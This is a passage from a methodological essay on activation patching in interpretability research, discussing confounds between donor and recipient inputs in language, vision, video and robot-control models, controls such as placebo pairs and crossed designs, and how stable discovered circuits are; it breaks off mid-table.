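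The standard language tasks have systematic confounds too. In the corrupted inputs of the greater-than task, the start year always ends in 01, so a component that detects "01" could score as well as one that represents how late the year is. In subject-verb agreement tasks, most plural nouns end in "s", so a component that responds to spelling could be mistaken for one that responds to grammatical number. Using a range of early start years in the first task and adding plurals such as "children" and "geese" to the second would weaken these confounds.

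Even accidental confounds average out only if the measure can be negative as well as positive. The bowling study measured the length of a change in activations, which is never negative, so scene effects add to the average instead of cancelling. Mixing scenes can also cause problems because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the donor's activity may be incompatible with the recipient's context. If foreign activity usually damages the output, the scene effects will average below zero even when the researcher pairs the scenes at random.

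### How closely two inputs can match

| Pair | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| One-word swap in a sentence | Every other word | The word's frequency, its number of tokens, its other associations |
| Two photographs | Whatever the labels record | Background, lighting, framing, pose |
| A photograph and an edited copy | Most of the visible picture | Traces of the editing tool, unintended changes, how natural the result looks |
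| Two filmed clips | Often only the label | Everything listed for photographs, plus speed, timing and camera movement |
| Two rendered videos | The scene, the camera and the events up to a chosen moment | Side effects of the changed event, rendering errors |

Text allows the closest control, but swapping one word can still change more than one feature. Patching copies the activity at each position in the donor into the same position in the recipient, so one extra token shifts every later word out of place. Zhang and Nanda therefore use replacements with the same number of tokens. Word frequency can still differ. One landmark may be much more common in the training text than another, and a component could respond to how common a landmark is instead of its location.

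A swap can also change two relevant things at once. In indirect object experiments, Zhang and Nanda changed "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" so that Mary does the giving. This changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John", but it also moves the answer from the second name in the sentence to the first. Patching may then find components that carry the answer's position instead of its identity. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the opening two names with random ones and kept the positions fixed, almost every variant of the method found all three heads that copy the answer to the output. Patching with the first swap had missed most of these heads.

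For video, the closest equivalent to swapping a word is rendering matched versions of a scene. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two sets of matched videos. In IntPhys2, each computer-generated scene comes in four versions, two physically possible and two impossible. A probe gets credit for a scene only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random ratings would achieve one time in six. The other set, Minimal Video Pairs, has pairs of visually similar videos with opposite answers to the same question.

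They then checked which cues the pairs had left available. Repeating a single frame for the length of the clip removes all motion, while shuffling the frames removes only their order. On IntPhys2, the best probe for the V-JEPA 2.1 network scored 60.8% on the original videos, 15.7% on the repeated frames and 60.8% on the shuffled ones. A single frame was therefore not enough, but the order of the frames made no difference to the score, which is surprising for a test of physics. This suggests that something in the unordered set of frames distinguished possible from impossible clips, even in scenes designed to match. Other networks lost between 16 and 27 points when the same kind of probe was given shuffled frames, so this shortcut does not explain all the results.

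On Minimal Video Pairs, the score of a probe on the original V-JEPA fell from 87.3% to zero when the input was only a repeated frame. This may mean that the pairs match very well frame by frame. But a probe trained on moving video might also give the same answer for every still clip, which would make it fail every pair because each pair needs two opposite answers.

### Noise or a second photograph

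The oldest way to corrupt an image for patching is to add random noise. Both inputs then come from the same photograph, which avoids introducing a different background. But the noise degrades the whole image, so the comparison cannot distinguish a component that recognises a puppy from one that just needs a clear image.

Noise can also push the network into a state it never encounters in normal use. Zhang and Nanda studied this in text, where noise on a word's vector plays the same role. On clean indirect object sentences, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a word swap, they behaved the same way, with the two names exchanging roles. After noise, they split their attention between the names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally steer this attention brought back the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04)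 but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also made one early head appear to hurt performance on the task, although other evidence suggests that the head helps.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) introduces an image counterpart to the word swap. The method, NOTICE, applies to vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in words. It uses existing labels to find two photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model has to choose between two answers, here "puppy" and "goat". The puppy photograph is the donor and the goat photograph is the recipient.

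They tested two models, BLIP and LLaVA, on three datasets: photographs labelled by subject, verb and object; photographs of objects in different states, such as a modern or an ancient building; and small black-and-white photographs of facial expressions. Each task had 500 examples that BLIP had answered correctly. This was a narrow selection of the subject-verb-object photographs, because BLIP's accuracy on them was only 16.1%. The correct answer came first in 250 questions and last in the other 250, so that a preference for the first option would not systematically bias the results.

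Patching with these pairs identified MLP blocks in the middle layers, while patching with noise identified only the last ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues also looked for attention heads whose effects were at least two standard deviations above the average in every task. In BLIP, they found three: one links words to the matching parts of the image, one directs attention away from the named object, and one mainly reduces attention to uninformative patches that would otherwise dominate. In LLaVA, seven heads had large effects in every task whether they changed the image or the question, and all seven reduced attention to uninformative patches.

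The backgrounds in these pairs vary freely. Golovanevsky and colleagues accept this because vision transformers recognise objects in many settings, but a model that can recognise a goat anywhere can still contain components that respond to farmyards. Their comparison with edited images is better evidence. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint the changed element into the original photograph, and the pattern across layers was very similar to the one from separate photographs. This makes it less likely that backgrounds produced the layer-level result, although the edited images had other faults, such as extra fingers.

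The same heads recur across three very different datasets, which also makes an accidental confound unlikely. But a head that matters equally for goats, old buildings and angry faces presumably does not carry any one of those features. It is more likely to do general image processing.

### Editing a single object or attribute

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, tried to remove the background problem by changing only the part of the picture that a question asks about. For "Is the sofa red?", a language model proposes an alternative such as green, a segmentation tool outlines the sofa, and an editing tool repaints it. They drew 12,647 yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations from a large public dataset. They checked the edits by eye and discarded about 10% that had failed or spilled outside the target region.

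They used LLaVA's image encoder to measure the cosine similarity between image features before and after each kind of change. A similarity of 1 means the features point in the same direction.

| Change to the image | Colour questions | Indoor-object questions | Action questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit (V-SEAM) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Weakest noise tested | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Redrawing the whole image | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
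| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Strongest noise tested | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Local edits disturb the features least. But high similarity alone does not show that the right thing changed, because an edit that changed nothing would score a perfect 1 and weak noise scores nearly as high. The main layer-level result is that in both models tested, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, information about objects connected with the question in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. Some of this difference could come from the size of the edits, since those for actions are larger than those for colours.

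Wang, Hu and Jiang also kept a question only if the model answered correctly on the original image and changed its answer on the edited one. This guarantees an effect to trace, but the average then describes only cases in which the edit changed a correct answer, including any in which a flaw in the edit caused the change.

V-SEAM's best-known finding is that helpful attention heads differ between objects, attributes and relations, while harmful heads are largely the same for all three. This result does not depend on the edits, because V-SEAM found the heads on the original images, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer. In InstructBLIP, removing the ten most helpful heads lowered average accuracy from 87.0% to 82.3%, while accuracy was 87.3% after removing ten random heads.

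Editing part of an image can also cause less visible, systematic changes in the rest of it. Many current tools compress the whole image into a compact code, edit part of the code, and then decode everything. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this process leaves a subtle trace across the entire picture, including regions that nobody edited. They attributed 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum to compression and decoding alone. Detectors of AI-generated images had relied largely on this trace instead of the newly painted content, so neural networks can pick it up. *DinoLizer* (2025) handles the same trace by training a detector to treat "decoded but not edited" as a separate category. *Order within Chaos* (2026) describes seams that can appear around the edited region.

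If every donor is an original photograph and every recipient has gone through such a tool, the trace differs in every pair, and nobody will spot it by eye. It probably matters little for a question about the colour of a sofa, because it would affect the answer only if it pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". V-SEAM's questions also have roughly equal numbers of each answer, so a push towards "no" should help on about half of them and hurt on the rest, as long as the later selection preserved the balance. Neither protection applies to a study that measures the whole difference in activations. A simple remedy is to put the original through the same compression and decoding, so that both images carry the trace.

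Changing only the colour of an object creates a different systematic confound. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, copied activity from a run on a yellow banana into a run on a blue one, with the question unchanged. Replacing the activity at every token in one layer switched 60 to 84% of answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. But a blue banana is also unusual, as is every recoloured object in the dataset. The activity of a component that detects "wrong colour for this object" would differ between the runs as reliably as that of one that detects the colour. Testing cars and shirts, which have no usual colour, would help to separate the two.

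### One image with two questions

The scene problem disappears if both runs use the same image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed models a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour strawberries usually are. Since both questions use the same image, differences in background or editing traces can't explain the result.

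With this design, however, patching finds components that respond to whether the question calls for the picture or for general knowledge, and it may miss those that read the colour from the picture. The wording is also a confound, because one question always contains "here" and the other "usually". On a second, smaller dataset, which used "generally" instead of "usually" but kept "here", the researchers recovered 66 of the 74 heads that had promoted the switch between answers. The heads are therefore unlikely to be responding to the word "usually" itself.

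To see how much their results depended on what differed between the two inputs, Lietzow and colleagues repeated the analysis, keeping the question fixed and switching between the original and recoloured images. About 61% of the heads they found this way had also appeared in the main analysis. They then disabled the promoting heads from each analysis and counted how many answers switched to the competing colour.

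| Model | Heads from changing the question: knowledge answers / picture answers switched | Heads from changing the image: knowledge answers / picture answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

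Lietzow and colleagues conclude from both analyses that answers based on the picture are harder to disrupt, and the percentages support that. But in three of the five models the pattern also reverses. Heads found by changing the question matter mostly for answers from general knowledge, while heads found by changing the image matter mostly for answers from the picture. Nobody would have expected this from an overlap of 61%. Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing the two questions with the two images to test whether the heads respond to the conflict beyond the separate effects of question and image.

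## Tests that separate the intended feature from the scene

Several controls can separate the intended feature from whatever accompanies it. Lietzow and colleagues, for example, propose crossing two questions with two images. Most of these controls need only a few more inputs than the original pair. Researchers should decide beforehand which result would count against their claim, because almost any set of patching scores is easy to explain afterwards.

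### Placebo pairs

A placebo pair consists of two inputs that share the intended feature but come from different scenes. In the bowling study, it could be two gutter balls on different lanes or two strikes, although the pins scatter differently in every strike. The researcher patches from one clip to the other, using the same components and measure as the main experiment. If a component carries the outcome, the placebo effect should be much smaller than the effect of patching in a strike. If patching in a gutter ball from another lane changes the measure as much as a strike does, the main experiment gives no reason to think that the component carries the outcome.

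A placebo pair is especially useful for a measure that can't be negative, such as the length Chereddy used, because zero is then the wrong baseline.

One placebo pair gives only one baseline. With 19 placebo pairs, a main effect larger than all 19 would occur by chance one time in 20 if the outcome made no difference. But this calculation assumes that the scenes in the placebo pairs differ as much and in the same ways as those in the main pair. For example, if every placebo pair shows two gutter balls filmed by the same fixed camera, adding more pairs can't reveal an effect of camera angle.

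### Every outcome in every scene

A placebo pair measures only the effect of the scene. To test whether the effect of the outcome depends on the scene, a researcher needs a strike and a gutter ball from each lane.

An invented example uses one MLP block and four clips, a strike and a gutter ball on each of two lanes. The recipient is the gutter ball on lane A. ViViT gives strikes and gutter balls the same label, so the researcher needs a separate outcome readout, such as a probe trained on clips from many other lanes to output the probability of a strike. For the unpatched recipient, the readout is 0.10. The researcher then copies the block's activity from each of the other three clips into the recipient in turn.

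| Donor | Readout | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gutter ball, lane A (the recipient itself) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Strike, lane A | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| Gutter ball, lane B | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| Strike, lane B | 0.70 | +0.60 |

Someone who had only the lane-B strike and the lane-A gutter ball would see the last row and report an effect of 0.60. The other rows allow us to split it into the three parts defined earlier:

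- Feature part: 0.50
- Scene part: 0.40
- Interaction: 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.40 = −0.30

A gutter ball from lane B thus produces two-thirds of the apparent effect, even though no pins fall. When both donors come from lane B, the effect of a strike is only 0.20 larger than that of a gutter ball (0.60 − 0.40), compared with 0.50 larger when both come from lane A. The block seems to carry some information about the outcome, but much less than the original pair suggested, and less on lane B than on lane A.

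How much of the 0.60 is due to the scene depends on the order in which we change the lane and the outcome. If we change the lane first, it accounts for 0.40 and the outcome for 0.20. If we change the outcome first, it accounts for 0.50 and the lane for 0.10. Averaging the two orders gives 0.35 for the outcome and 0.25 for the lane. It is therefore better to publish all four rows than any single split.

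Part of an interaction can come from the scale of the readout, because probabilities get compressed near 0 and 1. Converting the readouts to log-odds tests for this. The three changes become 2.6, 2.2 and 3.0, and the interaction is about −1.8, so compression does not explain it here. If the lane-B strike had given a readout of 1.00, the interaction in the original units would have been zero. The block would then respond to the lane and the outcome separately, and "carries the outcome" would be true but incomplete.

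All four rows use the same recipient, and the choice of recipient can also affect the result. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the effect measured by activation patching depends partly on the states of the model's other components. They argue that changing the estimator or patching larger units does not reliably remove this dependence, and that researchers should use it as a diagnostic instead. In the bowling example, this means repeating the experiment with a gutter ball from lane B as the recipient. If the numbers change a lot, the block's effect depends on what the rest of the network has computed from the lane.

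Crossing lanes with outcomes does not remove a systematic confound, such as a faster ball in both strikes.

### Donors with the same structure and different content

In text, the closest thing to a new scene is a new set of words in the same structure. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used this control to study how language models pick up a rule from examples in a prompt. Each example is three arbitrary words. Under the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, and under the ABB rule, it repeats the second. The model has to supply the last word of an unfinished example.

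Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, followed the ABA rule 17% of the time after one example, but almost always after ten. Wessel copied the activity of three groups of attention heads from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, using 200 prompts per rule. Accuracy on the ABA rule rose to 88%.

The donor and recipient shared their words, however, so the patch might have carried the answer instead of the rule. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have raised accuracy to 99%, the model's own accuracy with ten examples. This is not convincing, because copying the answer imperfectly would also give less than 99%. Donors that follow the same rule but share no words with the recipient provide better evidence. Wessel tried these on one group, the induction heads, which are supposed to continue the abstract pattern. The table shows accuracy on the ABA rule with one example in the prompt.

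| Model | No patch | Induction heads, same words | Induction heads, different words | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 30.0% |

If the different-word donors had left accuracy at the level of the unpatched model, the claim that these heads carry an abstract rule would have failed. In Llama, changing the words made no difference. In Gemma, 69% of the improvement remained, and in Qwen 52%, so the heads seem to carry both the rule and something about the particular words. The rise to 88% has no such control, because Wessel did not use different-word donors for all three groups together. The last column controls for the choice of heads, not the donor, and rules out the possibility that activity from a longer prompt helps wherever one puts it.

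Wessel also used two donors with one recipient, which contained no examples, only the first two words of an unfinished one. With activity from an ABA donor, Gemma gave the first word 56% of the time, compared with 1% without a patch. With activity from an ABB donor, it gave the second word 73% of the time, compared with 8% without a patch. Because the recipient was the same, only the donor can explain the difference.

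Patching from a donor that uses other words should work if the component carries a rule, but not if it carries one particular item. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested a claim of the second kind, using prompts that conflict with a word's usual meaning. Patching from the same item restored the answer almost fully or more than fully in every model. The study also tried 50 patches per model from randomly chosen other items, and the average recovery was negative. The effect therefore depended on the item, as the study claimed.

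Sometimes a control changes the interpretation of a patching result. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) examined how language models recognise emotions in text. Within one set of texts, patching from a donor with the same emotion succeeded in 44.6 to 62.5% of attempts. But patching from a donor in another set with a different emotion, such as rage instead of grief, succeeded every time in all three models shown. If the patched component carried the identity of the emotion, donors with the wrong emotion should have succeeded less often. The study concludes that the patch signals that the text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the emotion from the words in the recipient text.

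These donors still share a format with the recipient. All of Wessel's prompts use the same separators and line breaks, so the heads could depend on that layout. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) therefore measures both how much patching each attention head raises the probability of the right answer and whether the head's activity is similar for prompts that express the same concept in different formats. A head could score highly on the first measure and poorly on the second.

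### Patching across scenes in robots

The effect of copied activity is easier to see in robot control, because it shows in where the arm moves. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a model's activity while it performed task A in scene A, then copied that activity, step by step, into a run where the model saw scene B and was instructed to do task B. The arm should adjust to the objects in scene B if the activity represents a task that the model can apply to whatever it sees, but should repeat its path from scene A if the activity represents fixed positions.

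The models almost never completed task B after the patch, but any serious damage to the activity would have had the same result. Grant and colleagues therefore checked whether the arm's movements were closer to those recorded for task A or for task B.

| Model | Completed task B | Movements closer to task A |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% |
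| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% |

The last column leaves out near-ties, which make up 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA. For GR00T, the figure falls from 57.0% to 6.7% when the comparison uses the gripper's speed and direction instead of the model's action outputs. Random changes of the same size produced only chance-level results, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the repeated paths. The evidence is strong for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, but it is not enough to generalise to all robot models.

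Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm, using two tasks. The arm performed the copied task instead of the instructed one in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It did so in none of 49 trials without a patch and in 1 of 48 with a random change of equal size. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the patched arm went to the object's old position, and it sometimes closed its gripper on nothing.

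This result is very clean, but I interpret it more narrowly than Grant and colleagues, who say that the model's motor programs are tied to absolute coordinates.

The patches replaced activity in the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's movements, where it is probably close to a finished command. Copying a finished command reproduces the old movement even if the model originally computed it by locating the object. Without the patches, the arm went to the moved object, so the model as a whole can use the scene. In four of the five models, an edit at the positions of the instruction words also restored the choice of goal when there was no instruction, which suggests that earlier stages carry the goal in some other form.

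A different approach is to sort a model's internal features by how widely they occur. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break activity into a few active features from a large dictionary. They labelled 30 features by hand for each of two datasets and trained a simple classifier to separate general features from memorised ones. General features tend to switch on briefly in many episodes, for example at every grasp, while memorised features stay on for much of an episode and occur in only one or a few scenes.

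In one layer of π0.5, after training on the LIBERO benchmark of 130 tasks, the classifier labelled 2,012 of 2,044 features (98.4%) as memorised. After training on DROID, a more varied dataset with 1,545 tasks, the share across four layers was 89.2%. Swann and colleagues recommend focusing on the comparison between datasets, which is more reliable than the exact percentages. They left ambiguous features out of the hand-labelled set, so the classifier's near-perfect accuracy on that set is little evidence of how well it handles borderline cases. A feature for a rare object can be hard to tell from a feature for a rare scene. For example, one feature responded most strongly to grasping chess pieces in a particular office, but also responded weakly to chess boards elsewhere.

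They also tested two general features by adding them to the model's activity in several tasks. One is normally active when the gripper is above an object. In all three tasks, adding it made the robot hover over the target instead of picking it up. The other is active while the robot carries an object, and adding it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

This is good evidence that the features work across tasks, but Grant and colleagues point out that it can't separate an object from its usual position, because the two appeared together in training. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had less success with single features. In π0.5, editing one feature in the vision-language part barely changed the robot's success rate, while edits to the part that generates movements usually made the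 success rate collapse. They conclude that such edits cannot cleanly isolate causal variables.

Running every control on a robot model takes a lot of computation, so researchers may want to use gradient estimates instead of exact patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that the estimates closely tracked exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, especially in early layers.

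### Swapping or masking the background

When nobody has filmed a strike on lane B, a researcher can try to create the footage by pasting the bowler, ball and pins from lane A onto lane B. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated this for photographs. One network separates the foreground from the background, another fills the hole where the foreground was, and a program pastes the foreground onto a different background. For Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land, they needed only 287 labelled images to train the first network.

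Background swapping was developed for training classifiers, not for testing circuits, but the results show how much a background can matter. When every training image showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, an ordinary classifier reached only 33.4% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background. Training on swapped backgrounds raised this to 92.2%. Backgrounds can mislead large general-purpose models too. Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% on its worst combination, even though it was instructed to ignore the background.

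In a patching experiment, the swapped images serve as donors. If a component carries the outcome, its effect should follow the foreground, so a strike pasted onto the gutter ball's lane should still act like a strike. An effect that follows the lane counts against the claim.

In *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, Bunnapradist tried a similar comparison on toy images in which each class had its own background colour and pair of shapes. Swapping the network's internal information about background colour changed the predicted class as intended in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for the colour of a shape and 68% for its type. The network had classified every image correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal that it relied mostly on the background.

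Swapped images can be unnatural, with visible seams, missing shadows or light from the wrong direction. Roder and Schweighofer found that even filling the hole left by the foreground with scrambled pixels could work well, but their classifier was trained on such images. A circuit study usually examines a network that has never seen them, so the seams might produce an effect. As with edited photographs, the remedy is to process both images the same way, by also pasting each foreground back onto its own filled-in background.

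Masking is simpler, since the researcher only has to blank out the background, but it creates even stranger inputs. In bowling, it is also unclear what counts as background, because masking the lane would remove the gutter and much of the evidence that the ball went into it.

If masking the background changes nothing, the model may be using the foreground, or it may not be using the image much. Masking only the foreground would distinguish the two. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which robots kept making similar movements after researchers had masked the images completely. The paper also introduces a score for how much of a robot model's decision comes from irrelevant parts of the image. In a cup-stacking task, the model relied more on background, texture and shadows in failed trials than in successful ones.

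### Patching only part of the image

A researcher can avoid editing the images by copying activity only at certain positions. In the bowling study, one run would patch the tokens that cover the ball and pins, and another would patch all the remaining tokens. If only the second patch has an effect, that may suggest that the component carries the scene, but it doesn't prove it.

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave models simple images of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. Using 100 pairs of images, they swapped the activity for the left and right squares so that the colours stayed the same and only their order changed. Patching the tokens of the squares alone did not reliably change the answer. When they also patched the strips of empty background in line with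 the squares, the model gave the colour of the square on the other side.

The background tokens therefore carried the intended feature, the position of the squares. Attention moves information between tokens, so tokens over the bowling pins could also carry information about the lighting.

The object tokens may carry information even when patching them alone doesn't change the answer. When Cui and colleagues removed the position information supplied by the image encoder, patching the squares alone did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20 of the language model. The language model can work out the order of the squares itself, but the encoder's signal normally hides this.

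Region-restricted patching is more informative when combined with a crossed design. If patching in the background tokens from a strike on the same lane has an effect, information about the outcome has probably spread to those tokens. If patching in the same tokens from a gutter ball on another lane has an effect, they also carry information about the scene.

### Looking for suspicious links in the network

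The controls so far require the researcher to choose a second scene or a region in advance. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, instead search a vision transformer for links that look spurious. They train a simpler stand-in for the network's MLP blocks, which expresses the computation in terms of concepts such as "wheels" or "graffiti". Its weights show how strongly each concept promotes another. Chen et al. then count how often two concepts are active in the same image.

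The method flags a concept that strongly promotes a class but is rarely active in images of that class. Concepts that strongly promote the class and are often active in those images count as causal. In a transformer trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, the method flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", two cues that earlier researchers had also found.

That definition misses the most serious confounds. If almost every image of bowling shows a polished wooden lane, the feature for the lane will be active nearly every time the class appears, and the method will label it causal. The method can find only confounds that are often absent from the images. The stand-in also represents attention only indirectly, so it could not test both parts of Chereddy's claim about attention and MLP blocks.

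Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of backgrounds on Waterbirds. They found one circuit for images with water and one for images with land, kept the concepts that appeared in both, and replaced the activity of each other concept with its average. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of random concepts lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%, so the improvement depended on which concepts were removed.

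However, they report no results for birds on water, where the same edit might do harm. The two circuits may also differ in more than the background. In the standard training set, about 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds and 98% of the birds on land are landbirds. Unless the researchers balanced the images, some of the concepts they removed could describe birds rather than backgrounds.

This kind of search can start from a single image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reads a circuit from one image that contains a suspected cue, such as graffiti on a freight car, and identifies the part that responds to the cue. The researchers then disable that part and test the model on other images, some with only the cue and some with the actual object. Disabling it made the model rely less on the cue, with little loss of overall accuracy. The evidence for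 this comes from the other images, since the single image only suggested what to test.

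## How much a component's effect varies from input to input

A circuit found on one image suggests what to test on other images, but the measured effects usually differ from image to image. Some of this variation is harmless. An attention head that adds 0.3 to the logit difference on one sentence and 0.6 on another may be performing the same function in both. But if the head adds nothing on a third sentence, or makes the wrong answer more likely, that sentence is an exception to a general claim about the head, and averaging over many sentences can hide it.

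### An exact score for one pair, an estimate for the average

The per-pair effect S(e, x, x′) of a component or edge e is exact, because repeating the patch with the same two inputs repeats the same calculation. Researchers estimate the average effect μ(e) from a limited number of pairs, so their estimate is uncertain. With n independent pairs, the typical error is σ(e)/√n, where σ(e) is the standard deviation of the per-pair effects. With one pair, the typical error is σ(e), which cannot be estimated from that pair alone.

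Méloux and colleagues measured this variation on the indirect object and greater-than tasks by patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the size of its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP) instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the size of the mean.

If the effects followed a bell curve, about 2% of pairs would have the opposite sign from the average at a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.5, and 16% would at a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 0.5, someone who patches one pair exactly would usually get the direction of the average effect right, but would misjudge its size by more than a third about half the time.

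EAP tends to give smaller means and standard deviations than the exact scores do, but a higher ratio between them. Some of the variation in a gradient-based study is therefore approximation error rather than inconsistency in the network itself. The share is hard to estimate for larger models, because Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to calculate exact scores only for GPT-2 small.

The choice of the second input also matters, even when the clean input stays the same. A separate experiment corrupted sentences by adding random noise to their word vectors, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. Different amplitudes led to different circuits, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

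### From varying scores to varying circuits

With a ratio of 0.5 and 100 independent pairs, the average effect has a typical error of 5%. But a circuit depends on how the edges rank, and many edges have similar averages. Suppose two edges on either side of the cut-off have true averages of 0.100 and 0.102. With 100 pairs, the weaker edge will rank higher about 39% of the time if their errors are independent. A new dataset can therefore change which edges are in the circuit even if the network processes every input the same way.

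Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change when the data changes, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They redrew the original dataset 100 times by bootstrap resampling, generated new datasets, and paraphrased the prompts. For each method, they compared the resulting circuits with one another and measured the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which a circuit gives a different answer from the full model.

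They did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, so the published averages cover different sets of tasks. The table also gives averages recalculated without subject-verb agreement.

| Change to the data | Jaccard index, published | Jaccard index, without agreement | Circuit error, published | Circuit error, without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
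| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The missing task makes the published rows hard to compare, especially for circuit error. When all rows cover the same tasks, the error is almost the same for paraphrasing as for new datasets, but the published rows make it look half as large. This restriction leaves the order of the Jaccard indices unchanged and widens the gap between bootstrapping and the other two methods. The agreement task had raised the bootstrap average partly because GPT-2 small's circuit for it was a single edge, which gave an uninformative overlap of 1. Under bootstrapping, none of the other seven combinations of model and task reached 0.8, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable.

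Circuits were more stable across new datasets than across bootstrap resamples of the old one, which is odd. For datasets of the same size, the difference between two averages has a variance of about 2σ²/n whether the data are resampled or new. If the new data also come from a slightly different distribution, the circuits should differ more. A difference in dataset size or some other setting seems a more likely explanation than the one Méloux and colleagues give, which is that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise.

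The circuit errors support the same conclusion. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Circuits with such a high error barely describe the behaviour, so it is not surprising that they also differ from one another.

A low Jaccard index can also exaggerate the instability, because it gives an edge near the cut-off the same weight as a vital one. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small while varying the data and the method. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in more than 70% of them. The circuits seem to share a small stable core, with a changing set of weaker edges around it.

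How researchers summarise the scores also affects which edges they select. One greater-than circuit in the instruction-trained Llama model had 28 edges. When Méloux and colleagues changed only the replacement activity used in patching, they got 16 of those 28 edges. When they also took the median of the scores instead of their sum, they got ten edges, only three of which were among the 28. All three circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs. Extreme values have little effect on a median, so a few very large scores may have determined much of the original circuit.

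### Components that recur across examples

A more direct way to measure consistency is to find a separate circuit for each example and check how often the same parts recur. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this with 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each example's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest scores, and the task's circuit was every unit that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. "Reuse" is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

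They ran the analysis once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons. They also checked whether each circuit was specific to its task. For each task, they set the activity of its circuit to zero and measured the drop in accuracy, then measured the drop on the same task when they disabled each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. The specificity gap is the drop from disabling the task's own circuit minus the average drop from disabling the others. A gap of zero means that disabling another task's circuit hurts accuracy just as much, on average.

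| Units and scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
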